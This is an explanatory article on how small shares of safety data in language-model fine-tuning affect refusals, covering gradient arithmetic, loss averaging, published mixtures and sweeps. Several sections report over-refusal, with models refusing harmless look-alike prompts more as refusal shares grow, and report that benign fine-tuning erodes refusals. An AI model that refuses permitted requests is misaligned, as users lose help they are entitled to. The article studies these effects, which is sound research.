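# Keeping safety behaviour when safety data is a small part of fine-tuning

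## Safety data as a minority in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a general-purpose language model into an assistant, or adapts an assistant to a particular job. Developers usually fine-tune on a mixture of data that mostly teaches skills such as mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions. Only a few examples in every hundred show the model how to behave when a request is dangerous. The developer wants the model to learn both the skills and the safe behaviour, and to keep behaving safely when someone trains it again later. The relevant research consists of an older statistical literature on learning from imbalanced data and a newer set of experiments on language models.

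### Where safety examples come in

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate given answers, token by token. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer of each pair more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

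Few developers publish what data goes into each stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports this for a family of open models, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. In the SFT mixture for the smaller of the two reasoning models, 89,642 of the 2,268,468 prompts, or just under 4%, came from three safety datasets. For the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning, 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts were safety data, or about 5%.

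A safety example pairs a request with the answer the developer wants. The rest of the fine-tuning mixture is capability data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke an earlier model into harmful output, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write safe answers, mostly refusals, which were then checked by hand. A typical example is a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house, paired with a refusal. Safety data also need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Someone who asks how to kill weeds, for example, should get gardening advice. For a Brazilian-Portuguese model, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) combined 1,539 refusals with 280 helpful answers to harmless requests so that the model would not become a "blind refuser".

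### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The two kinds of request call for two measurements. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of harmful test requests that the model fulfils, so lower is safer. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, write it as a simple average over a set H of harmful requests:

ASR = (requests in H whose answer a judge marks unsafe) / (all requests in H)

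The judge is usually another language model. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, especially those that resemble harmful ones, and a tester can measure it as the percentage of such requests that the tested model refuses. XSTest, a test set for this purpose, contains 250 harmless prompts that look unsafe and 200 contrasting prompts that are unsafe, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026).

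Neither ASR nor the over-refusal rate means much alone. A model that refuses every message has an ASR of 0%, but its over-refusal rate is 100% and nobody could use it. A model that answers everything has the opposite scores. The same training data also affect both numbers. Bianchi and colleagues found that large amounts of safety data led models to reject safe questions that merely looked unsafe. If ASR falls from 20% to 2% after a change to the mixture, the developer still has to find out whether the model now recognises harmful requests or only refuses messages that contain certain words.

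### The mixture loss

A hypothetical fine-tuning mixture has 297,000 capability examples and 3,000 safety examples, so safety data makes up 1% of the total. If training draws examples at random in batches of 128, the batch size Bianchi and colleagues used, each batch contains an average of 1.28 safety examples, and one pass through the data takes about 2,344 updates.

The quantity that training lowers is a weighted sum:

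L = p·L_safety + (1−p)·L_capability

L_safety is the average loss on safety examples, which is high when the model gives the wanted answers a low probability. L_capability is the same average for everything else. The weight p is the probability that a random draw produces a safety example, here 0.01. (This assumes that each example counts equally in the loss; averaging over tokens would give long answers more weight.)

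Training lowers L by taking small steps against its gradient, which records how the loss responds to a change in each parameter. Write g_s for the gradient of the safety loss and g_c for that of the capability loss. At p = 0.01 the gradient of the mixture is

g = 0.01·g_s + 0.99·g_c

If the two gradients are equally long, capability data have 99 times the pull on the parameters. To a first approximation, one step of size η then changes the safety loss by

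−η·(0.01·‖g_s‖² + 0.99·g_s·g_c)

The first term is the contribution of the safety examples, and it always lowers the safety loss. The second is a side effect of training on mathematics, code and other capability data, and its sign depends on the inner product g_s·g_c. When that product is zero and safety data make up 1% of the mix, safety improves at one hundredth of the speed of a run on safety data alone. When it is positive, the capability data also lower the safety loss. A negative product is called a gradient conflict, and at a 1% share even a small conflict can cancel the contribution of the safety examples. For gradients of equal length, this happens when the angle between them is about 90.6 degrees, and at any wider angle the safety loss rises.

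Safety data can have more than 1% of the influence on training even when they make up 1% of the mix, because a model that handles harmful requests badly has a high safety loss and often a large safety gradient, while the gradient from well-practised skills may be small. The share p affects how fast the model learns safe behaviour more than where training would eventually end up. If some parameter setting fits both kinds of data as well as either can be fitted alone, it minimises L for every p between 0 and 1. But real runs stop long before that point, so a small p hurts by slowing the learning of safe behaviour.

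### Class imbalance and where the comparison fails

Statisticians call a similar problem class imbalance. One category in the training data is far rarer than another, and the rare one often matters more. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning*, give bank fraud and rare diseases as standard examples. If 1% of card transactions are fraudulent, a program that labels every transaction legitimate is right 99% of the time but catches no fraud. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) reports accuracy of at least 99.9% for all five models it compares, and warns that the figure is misleading for this reason.

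The gradient arithmetic above matches the usual account of how imbalance harms learning. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) reviews research in which gradients from the common class dominate the early updates, and performance on the rare class can drop at first. Under extreme imbalance, a model may predict the common class every time.

A fraud detector produces one label per transaction, while a language model produces a long string of tokens, and the choice between refusing and complying seems to depend largely on the first few. Guo and colleagues took versions of Llama 3.1 8B that refused far less often after further training and forced each answer to begin with an apology. Without retraining, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. So only five tokens of a hundred-token refusal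 may teach the model to refuse, and counting the examples or tokens in the safety data doesn't show this.

The other difference is that most capability data do not contradict safety data. Legitimate and fraudulent transactions can look nearly identical, and there every legitimate one pushes the predicted chance of fraud down. A worked quadratic equation implies nothing about how to answer a would-be burglar. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, give this intuition a mathematical form. They minimise the capability loss plus λ times the safety loss, which is the mixture loss again with λ = p/(1−p), or about 0.0101 at a 1% share. For a model flexible enough to fit the data, they prove that the capability lost at the optimum is at most

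λ · Σ D(x) · KL(safe answer to x ‖ capability answer to x)

The sum covers only prompts x in both datasets, D(x) is the frequency of x in the safety data, and KL measures how far the two datasets' target answers diverge. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero. The guarantee for safety is weaker because it contains a term proportional to 1/λ, which is 99 when safety data is 1% of the mix and 1 when the split is even. This guarantee limits the possible damage to safety but doesn't show that any occurs.

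Their experiments fit the theorem but provide little evidence about refusals, because they used Orca, a set of general instructions with answers, in place of safety data. Capability fell least for code, which overlaps least with Orca.

The comparison with fraud still partly holds. In nearly all the capability examples in a mixture, the answer gets straight on with the task. A model can learn this as a general tendency and apply it to harmful requests. Guo and colleagues found signs of this when they read out the next-token preferences at successive layers of a fine-tuned model. The signal for refusal still grew towards the final layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and higher. On that reading, "comply" and "refuse" are hidden classes, and the ratio between them in the invented mixture is 99 to 1 or worse, since some of the 3,000 safety examples are harmless requests that look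 harmful and have helpful answers.

### Dilution, forgetting and narrow learning

A high ASR after fine-tuning could have any of three causes. One is dilution, in which the model learns a safety behaviour weakly because other data in the same training run outweigh it. If dilution occurred in the invented mixture, the model would see its 3,000 safety examples one or two at a time over 2,344 updates and still comply with most harmful requests at the end. ASR would be high at every saved checkpoint. A low share of safety data doesn't always cause dilution, as a few hundred safety examples have sometimes been enough to teach the behaviour.

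Forgetting is the loss of a behaviour the model had already learned, caused by later training on other data. In this section the lost behaviour is safety, so an early checkpoint is safe and a later one isn't. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first reported that even harmless data can make a model less safe, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They took two chat models that already refused harmful requests and trained them for one epoch (one pass through the data) on Alpaca, a common set of everyday instructions. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories prohibited by the developers' usage policies, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Counting only scores of 5 is stricter than most measures of attack success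 rate (ASR), so these figures aren't directly comparable with most ASR figures. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, forgetting of the earlier safety training and a tension between being helpful and being harmless.

Later work has repeatedly confirmed the effect, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites four further studies that report it. Guo and colleagues report the most drastic result. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples, and its ASR rose from 0% to 85.7%. The same 25 or so updates lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 14 points, so the training was harsh enough to damage more than safety. However, a comparable run on Qwen 2.5 7B lowered MMLU by only 3 points and still raised ASR to 72.4%. The damage was usually far smaller with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added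 ones, but this protection weakened as the harmless data grew to 5,000 examples. After the 100-example runs, ten safety examples were enough to bring ASR back to 0%. "Forgetting" may therefore be too strong a word, since the model seems to have kept the ability to refuse but stopped using it.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues are more sceptical about how general the effect is. They trained four small open models with LoRA on five harmless datasets. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then rarer again. By the fifth epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were roughly as safe as before training, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer. Some of the apparent harm was measurement error. After training on multiple-choice questions, a model would answer a dangerous request with a single letter, which the automatic judge often marked unsafe. Their safety tests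 used only harmful prompts, including XSTest's 200 but none of its 250 harmless ones, so greater over-refusal could explain part of the Qwen model's improvement. The risk is still real, but its size depends on the model, the training settings and when the model is tested.

The remaining fault is narrow learning, in which the model learns the safety examples well but picks up a narrower rule than the developer meant, such as one about certain phrasings or topics. ASR is then low on requests like those in training and high on others. In *DataRx* (2026), a small number of examples from the safety dataset Aegis greatly reduced ASR when the main training data were school mathematics problems. Adding more Aegis examples raised ASR again in some cases, and the paper tentatively suggests that the model overfitted because the examples covered too few kinds of risk. Narrow learning can also appear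 as over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues describe models that react to particular words and refuse a question about where to shoot a photo.

The right remedy depends on which fault is present, because fixing one can worsen another. Drawing the 3,000 safety examples more often might overcome dilution, but it would also repeat the same few burglary requests, which makes narrow learning more likely. Nor would it help if a customer later fine-tuned the finished model on data with no safety examples.

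## Measuring how small the safety share is

A developer who suspects dilution first needs to know how diluted the safety data are. "1% safety data" can mean the safety share of the examples, of the tokens that count towards the loss, of the total loss, or of the gradient. These figures can differ by a factor of ten or more in a single run. Some depend on settings that seem unrelated to safety, such as how many examples are loaded into memory at once.

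### From examples to tokens

SFT usually computes the loss only on the answer's tokens. If a user hides a harmful request in a 900-word story and the target answer is a 60-token refusal, the example contributes only 60 tokens to the loss.

Suppose that all 3,000 safety examples in the invented mixture are refusals averaging 60 tokens, and that the 297,000 capability answers average 600. The safety share of the tokens is then

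(3,000 × 60) / (3,000 × 60 + 297,000 × 600) ≈ 0.10%

The safety share by tokens is a tenth of the share by examples. For a reasoning model whose capability answers average 6,000 tokens, the token share would be 0.01%, unless the safety answers also contained long reasoning.

Safety data are rarely all refusals. If 1,000 of the 3,000 safety examples are harmless requests with full 600-token answers, safety data's share of training tokens rises to 0.40%, but refusals make up only 0.07% of training tokens. A single figure for safety tokens would therefore hide how little of the training shows the model how to refuse.

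Real mixtures show the same gap between examples and tokens. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch, then fine-tuned one version on mathematics and code with some pretraining text mixed in. The pretraining text made up 4.96% of the conversations but 2.46% of the tokens that counted towards the loss.

### Averaging and packing

Whether the token count or the example count matters more depends on how the software averages the loss. Take two examples with n₁ and n₂ answer tokens, whose token losses add up to l₁ and l₂. The software can average over tokens or over examples:

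per token: L = (l₁ + l₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

per example: L = (l₁/n₁ + l₂/n₂) / 2

If one example is a 60-token refusal and the other is a 600-token solution, the refusal gets 9% of the weight under the first formula and 50% under the second.

Developers can switch between the two by accident. When a batch is too large for memory, a technique called gradient accumulation processes it in pieces and combines their gradients. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly documented recipe for turning pretrained models into assistants, reports that models trained with the team's code performed differently from models trained elsewhere. The team traced most of the gap to a widely used library that averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results. Averaging across processors causes the same problem.

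In the invented mixture, one refusal in a batch of 128 examples has 0.08% of the weight if the software processes the whole batch together, 0.14% if it processes two examples at a time, and 0.78% if it processes them one at a time. The data and the stated batch size are the same in all three cases.

Lambert and colleagues fixed this by summing the token losses instead of averaging them, and adjusting the learning rate to match. Every token then counts equally, which they found generally gave better results on their early mixtures. They measured average performance, so the result doesn't show whether refusals improved or got worse. Averaging per example would give the refusals about ten times as much weight, but it would also give more weight to every other short answer, so a one-letter reply to a multiple-choice question would count as much as a full proof.

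Developers often pack several examples into one long sequence to avoid wasting computation on padding, and the "batch size" then counts sequences, not examples. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) fine-tuned several open models on multilingual safety data mixed with general instructions. For Apertus, they packed 2,260,005 examples into sequences of up to 4,096 tokens and trained for 3,543 updates of 128 sequences each. That is about five examples per sequence, or 640 per batch. Their Llama and Olmo runs also used batches of 128 sequences but no packing, so each batch held 128 examples.

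Packing five examples into each sequence would raise the average number of safety examples per batch of the invented mixture from 1.28 to 6.4, and reduce the number of updates in one pass through the data from 2,344 to 469. Safety examples would still be 1% of all examples. But if the software averages the loss within each sequence and then across sequences, a refusal packed with four long answers gets about 2.4% of its sequence's weight. Refusals would then have about 0.12% of the total weight, close to their share of the tokens.

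Packing can also let the model attend to an unrelated conversation while it learns to refuse. Luo and colleagues prevented this by limiting attention to tokens in the same conversation.

### Loss and gradient during training

A developer can count examples and tokens before training starts, but the safety shares of the loss and the gradient change as the model learns. The table below uses the earlier invented mixture, with 3,000 refusals and no packing. It assumes that over 1,000 updates, the average loss per token falls from 2.0 to 0.1 on refusals and from 0.8 to 0.6 on capability answers. It also assumes that the gradient norm (the length of the gradient) falls from 4 to 0.2 for refusals and from 1 to 0.8 for capability data.

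| Safety share of | Per-token averaging, step 1 | Per-token averaging, step 1,000 | Per-example averaging, step 1 | Per-example averaging, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| examples | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| loss-bearing tokens | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| total loss | 0.25% | 0.017% | 2.5% | 0.17% |
| gradient | 0.40% | 0.025% | 3.9% | 0.25% |

The gradient share here is the weighted safety norm divided by the sum of the two weighted norms. With per-example averaging, the first value is 0.01 × 4 / (0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1), or 3.9%.

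The safety gradient shrinks because of how the loss is defined. The loss on a token is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Its derivative with respect to the model's raw score for that token is q − 1. At q = 0.2 the derivative is −0.8, and at q = 0.99 it is −0.01, so a token the model already predicts well hardly changes the parameters. Refusals tend to resemble one another, so a model can learn their wording quickly, while solutions to new mathematics problems keep containing numbers and steps that it can't predict.

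The share at step 1 is therefore a poor guide to the share at step 1,000. A developer who measures 3.9% at the start may conclude that the safety data has plenty of influence, though most of it will soon disappear. One who measures 0.25% later may give more weight to refusals the model has already learned. A small safety gradient can mean that the model has learned to refuse, or only that it has memorised the training refusals. Telling these apart requires testing the model on requests it has not trained on.

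Averaging the loss over a whole refusal can also hide a high loss on the first few tokens, which seem to matter most. If the loss is 2.0 on the first five tokens and 0.1 on the other 55, the average is 0.26. That looks low, but the model still gives each of the opening tokens a typical probability of only about 14%. The loss on the first five tokens is therefore worth logging separately.

To log the loss by group, the developer labels every example as a refusal, a harmless look-alike or capability data, and keeps the labels attached to the tokens through packing. With unpacked batches of 128, about 28% of batches from the invented mixture contain no safety example. It is therefore better to add up each group's losses and token counts over about 100 updates, then divide the total loss by the total token count.

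The gradient norm that training software normally reports is for the whole batch, so measuring it by group takes extra work. Every 100 updates, say, the developer can:

1. take 128 safety examples and 128 capability examples, the same ones each time;
2. compute the gradient of each set separately, without updating the model;
3. record the two norms and the inner product, which shows whether the gradients conflict;
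4. multiply each norm by the weight that its group has in the real loss.

This requires roughly two extra batches per hundred. The two sets should be the same size because the measured norm tends to be larger on small samples. If g is the true average gradient and σ² is the variation between examples, the expected squared norm measured on B random examples is ‖g‖² + σ²/B. Comparing the one or two safety examples in an ordinary batch with its 126 or so capability examples would therefore make the safety gradient look too large. Even with sets of equal size, the measurement is only a guide to the actual parameter change, because common optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient separately for each parameter.

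### Published mixtures

Most published figures count examples. In the Tülu 3 SFT mixture, Lambert and colleagues list three safety sources: 50,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, 50,000 from WildJailbreak and 10,983 from CoCoNot. Together they make up 110,983 of 939,344 prompts, or 11.8%. The share of refusals is lower, since some of the safety prompts are harmless. CoCoNot also includes requests that a model should not simply fulfil for reasons other than safety, such as incomplete questions or ones with no definite answer. Without CoCoNot, the safety share is 10.6%.

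Luo and colleagues built a smaller mixture from the Tülu 3 sources and set its proportions by tokens. Safety data supply 8.22 million of its 82.25 million answer tokens, or 10%. This share isn't directly comparable with one counted in conversations. If the safety answers are shorter than average, they make up more than 10% of the mixture's 264,612 conversations.

The Olmo 3 shares given earlier also count prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, reports that 10,957 examples in the mixture without long reasoning came from CoCoNot, about a tenth of that mixture's safety data. Ettinger and colleagues started fine-tuning on this mixture from a model that had already been through SFT for reasoning, so the share in the final mixture leaves out safety examples from that earlier training.

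Neuwinger and colleagues report how many examples came from each source and how heavily training sampled from it. Refusals made up 9.2% of the examples and 10.5% of the sampling weight, while harmless requests with helpful answers made up 8.9% and 16%. Together, this safety data was 18% of the examples but 26.5% of the sampling weight, mostly because training drew more heavily on the harmless requests. The weights apply to packed sequences, which also contain prompts, so they don't give the exact share of loss-bearing tokens either.

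| Mixture | What the figure counts | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues | prompts | 11.8% |
| Puro-2B's Tülu 3 mixture, Luo and colleagues | answer tokens | 10% |
| Olmo 3, smaller reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues | prompts | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3, without long reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues | prompts | 5.1% |
| Multilingual safety mixture, Neuwinger and colleagues | examples | 18.1% |
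| The same mixture | sampling weight | 26.5% |

All of these shares are well above the 1% in the invented mixture, which is a deliberately hard case. Neuwinger and colleagues designed their mixture to improve safety, so its safety share is weak evidence of ordinary practice.

Research on choosing data mixtures also tends to count examples. *CAUSALMIX* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports training 512 small models on different 100,000-example samples of the Tülu 3 data, with safety as one of five categories. The best proportions found this way may not suit a dataset whose capability answers are much longer.

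OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the composition of the fine-tuning mixtures for GPT, Claude and Gemini, so outsiders can't calculate their safety shares. Lambert and colleagues found in November 2024 that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had openly available post-training data. Published weights don't reveal the training mixture either. The available figures come mainly from open research projects with fairly small models, and the leading laboratories may use quite different proportions.

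### Long tasks in reinforcement learning

For agents that carry out tasks over many steps, the safety share can also be counted in trajectories, each a complete record of one attempt at a task. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to operate a computer by looking at screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. Their SFT data contained 2,740 trajectories. In 2,199 the agent did an ordinary task, in 460 it avoided a hazard such as a phishing page and finished the task, and in 81 it refused.

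Refusals were 3% of the trajectories, but each step of a trajectory became a separate training example. If every refusal took one step and every other trajectory took 15, refusals would be only 0.2% of the examples. Yet when Kang and colleagues left out the 81 refusals and ran the same number of training steps, ASR rose from 33.7% to 87.0%.

The same imbalance can arise in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues had the agent attempt each task eight times and scored every attempt at the end. An attempt's advantage is its score r minus the average score r̄ of the eight, and training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every step received the full advantage, an attempt with 30 steps would have 30 times the weight of an attempt with one. They therefore divided the advantage by the number of steps T:

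advantage per step = (r − r̄) / T

They also averaged over the tokens within each step, so that a long description of an action earned no extra weight.

Their reinforcement learning used only capability tasks, but dividing each attempt's weight by its number of steps matters more when safety tasks are in the mix, because a refusal can end a task in one step. Suppose 1% of attempts are one-step refusals, the rest take 30 steps, and all have advantages of the same size. The division raises the refusals' share of the weight from about 0.03% to 1%. The drawback is that each step of a long task then has a weaker effect, including any step where the agent made a serious mistake.

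Safety tasks can also drop out of reinforcement learning. If all eight attempts at a task get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Kang and colleagues removed such tasks from the batch. If attempts are independent, an agent that refuses a harmful task 95% of the time will refuse it in all eight attempts about 66% of the time. The safety share of the remaining tasks would therefore fall as the agent got better at refusing. It would also fall if the agent almost never refused, so the share should be reported with the attack success rate (ASR).

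### What to record before changing the mixture

- The number of examples and loss-bearing tokens for refusals, harmless look-alikes and capability data, and how often training draws on each source.
- How the software averages the loss, how many examples it processes at once, and whether it packs them.
- The loss of each group over time, on both training and held-out examples, with the first five tokens of refusals logged separately.
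- The gradient norm of each group and their inner product, measured at several points on samples of equal size.
- For reinforcement learning, the safety share of attempts, of steps, and of the tasks left after filtering.
- ASR and over-refusal before training and at each saved checkpoint.

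## Choosing how much safety data to include

Ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals in the fine-tuned Llama that Guo and colleagues tested, because the model had already learned to refuse. A developer who starts from a pretrained model has to teach refusal from scratch, which usually takes hundreds or thousands of examples. Several teams have looked for the right amount by training the same model on mixtures with different shares of safety data. In most of their experiments, the first few per cent produced most of the safety improvement, and larger shares often made the model refuse more harmless requests. It is less clear whether the share or the number of examples matters.

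### From 100 safety examples to 2,000

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues ran an early sweep over the amount of safety data. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, so safety data made up 0.5% to 9.1% of the total. They trained three pretrained models (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B) with LoRA for four epochs, and the results were similar for all three.

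Fine-tuned without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Harm scores from an automatic judge began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 examples, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the fine-tuning data, reduced them substantially. Ordinary skills hardly changed. On BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

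With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few such prompts. Most of their safety examples were refusals, so a more balanced set of 2,000 might have made the model less over-cautious.

The tests used direct requests and no jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. A model that faces determined attackers may need more than 1,000 safety examples. The tests also left open whether larger models need more.

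A mixture with "no safety data" may still contain some. Guanaco, a model fine-tuned on volunteers' conversations with no deliberate safety training, gave only 24 unsafe answers out of 50 when Bianchi and colleagues tested it. Its general data probably included some refusals. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a sweep that guards against this by removing refusals from a general mixture before adding different numbers of safety examples.

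### Raising the share at a fixed total

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the sweep closest in size to the invented mixture. They pretrained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuned them on 300,000 short conversations. By default, 10% of these were safety examples, a share based roughly on Tülu 3. They then varied the share from 0% to 60%, adjusting the number of general conversations to keep the total at 300,000.

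Attack success rate (ASR) was measured on eight sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks. For most sets, an attack counted as successful if any of five sampled answers to a request was harmful, which is stricter than judging a single answer. ASR dropped sharply once the mixture contained some safety data, but fell only modestly further beyond a 5% share, or 15,000 examples.

Scores on two broader tests barely changed. In one, the model chose which of four answers complied with a written set of values. In the other, it responded to moral dilemmas, such as whether to report fabricated results in a drug trial. Minder and colleagues conclude that pretraining determines these values. Another possible reason is that the answers to ordinary requests in their fine-tuning data also contained reflections based on the same written values, so even the mixture with no safety examples taught those values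 to some extent. Developers still have little reason to expect that more examples of refusing harmful requests will improve a model's judgement in moral dilemmas.

The invented mixture also has 300,000 examples, but only 1% of them are safety examples. On this evidence, raising that share towards 5% would probably improve ASR. Going from 5% to 10% would take another 15,000 safety examples and improve ASR much less.

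### Over-refusal at larger shares

ASR is measured only on harmful requests, so it can stay nearly flat even if extra safety data make a model refuse more harmless ones. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five Arabic-capable, already instruction-tuned models on refusals mixed with ordinary helpful examples, then measured how often they refused 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless ones.

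| Model | Before | 5% refusals | 20% refusals | 30% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6 / 10.6 | 93.5 / 26.1 | 96.2 / 34.9 | 95.5 / 35.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71.1 / 9.5 | 92.0 / 22.6 | 95.8 / 32.4 | 96.3 / 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.9 / 8.3 | 92.0 / 18.8 | 95.8 / 27.8 | 96.0 / 30.6 |
| ALLaM 7B | 86.2 / 19.4 | 92.4 / 17.7 | 94.7 / 25.8 | 94.7 / 28.1 |
| Fanar 9B | 74.7 / 28.8 | 79.0 / 8.6 | 86.8 / 13.3 | not tested |

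As the share of refusals in the training data grew, Llama and the two Qwen models refused more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, but harmless prompts made up a growing share of the added refusals. Training on 5% refusals made the larger Qwen model refuse 22 more harmful prompts per hundred and 11 more harmless ones per hundred. Going from 5% to 30% added only 4 more harmful prompts per hundred and 12 more harmless ones.

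Training on 30% refusals rather than 5% is a worse trade-off than it looks, because most users ask for nothing harmful. Suppose 1 request in 100 is harmful and the harmless ones resemble those in the test. For every 10,000 requests, the model trained on 30% refusals would refuse about 4 more harmful requests than the one trained on 5%, and about 1,165 more harmless ones. The number of extra harmless requests refused should be lower in practice, because many of the test's harmless prompts concern sensitive subjects, but it would have to be several hundred times lower to equal the number of extra harmful requests refused.

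The two Arabic-centred models behaved differently. Fanar started with the highest over-refusal of the five, and every mixture reduced it, probably because the helpful examples corrected this tendency. ALLaM refused slightly fewer harmless prompts after training on 5% refusals and more at every higher share. The effect of a given share therefore depends on the starting model, and a ratio that suits one model may be wrong for another.

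The numbers also need some caution because Zbib and colleagues did not keep the example counts for each ratio, and the amount of training differed between runs. In a separate comparison, they trained ALLaM four times on 20% refusals with the data files arranged differently, and it refused between 12.2% and 23.2% of harmless prompts. That range is about as wide as the gap between 5% and 30% in the table, so small differences between neighbouring ratios mean little. Answers that fail to refuse are also not always harmful. Of 44 answers that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, annotators judged 25 to be harmful and the rest to be confused, partly refused or safely redirected.

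*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports a related experiment on a Brazilian-Portuguese model that initially refused almost no harmful requests. The developers gave it a short second round of training on their 1,819 safety examples, mostly refusals, and a varying amount of general data. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as general data grew from 10% to 50% of the mixture, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The model refused every harmful test request when general data made up 30% or less of the mixture, and between 87.5% and 93.8% of them at higher levels.

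The safety test contained only 16 requests, so the whole decline comes from one or two answers. The over-refusal test had 34, and its rise at the end comes from two answers. The drop in wrongly refused requests from 11 to 2 is more convincing. The final model, trained with 48% general data, also did well on larger tests, refusing 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

### Share against absolute number

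Manacá's 1,819 safety examples make up about half of the second training mixture but only 0.6% of all the fine-tuning data, which includes 291,223 examples from the first round. To use these figures as a guide, another developer would need to know whether safety behaviour depends on the number of safety examples or on their share of the data. If it depends on the number, 1,819 might be enough for a mixture of any size, whereas keeping the same share would take ten times as many in a mixture ten times larger.

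The first-order formula for one training step shows when each answer would be right. One pass through N_s safety examples and N_c capability examples in batches of B takes (N_s + N_c)/B updates. Multiplying the change per update by that number gives

change in safety loss ≈ −(η/B)·(N_s·‖g_s‖² + N_c·g_s·g_c)

If the safety and capability gradients are at right angles, the second term is zero and only the number of safety examples matters. The model would learn as much from 3,000 safety examples mixed with 297,000 other examples as from the same 3,000 mixed with 27,000.

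If the safety and capability gradients conflict, training on capability data undoes some of the safety learning. Suppose the two gradients are equally long and their inner product is −0.005 times the squared length, which puts them at an angle of about 90.3 degrees. In the invented mixture, the capability data then cancel the effect of 1,485 of the 3,000 safety examples, leaving the equivalent of 1,515. If the developer doubles the capability data without adding safety examples, the capability data cancel 2,970 and leave 30. These figures are only illustrative, because gradients change a lot over a real run. But a conflict too small to notice in one batch could still make the share of safety data decisive.

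Experiments can't change the share, the number and the total size independently, because any two of them fix the third. Published sweeps differ in what they hold constant:

| Sweep | Safety examples | Other examples | Safety share of examples | Held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 100–2,000 | 20,000 | 0.5–9.1% | other examples |
| Minder and colleagues | 0–180,000 | 300,000–120,000 | 0–60% | total |
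| Mou and colleagues | 4,000 | 20,000–4,000 | 16.7–50% | safety examples |
| *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* | 1,819 | about 2,700–200 | 40–90% | safety examples |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 | 9,000–250 | 10–80% | safety examples |

In the first two sweeps, the number of safety examples and their share of the data rise together, so neither sweep can separate their effects. Comparing the two sweeps weakly suggests that the share matters more. Bianchi and colleagues saw a substantial improvement at 2.4% to 4.8%, and Minder and colleagues saw the curve flatten at about 5%, although their 5% contained 15 to 30 times as many safety examples. But Minder and colleagues also used jailbreaks and a stricter way of counting, which could explain why their models needed more examples.

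The other three sweeps better isolate the effect of the safety data's share. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) paired 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, then mixed the same 4,000 pairs with 4,000 to 20,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. They trained all the parameters of two models that already had some safety training. Adding more general data reduced both the safety gain and the damage to other skills.

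Their main comparison includes one of these mixtures, with 12,000 general examples. After training on it, Qwen 2.5 7B had an ASR of 16.3% on the WildJailbreak jailbreaks, compared with 0.05% after training on the 4,000 safety examples alone and 40.1% before any of this training. Some of the apparent loss of safety probably reflects less over-refusal, since Mou and colleagues report that the models trained on safety data alone often refused harmless instructions too.

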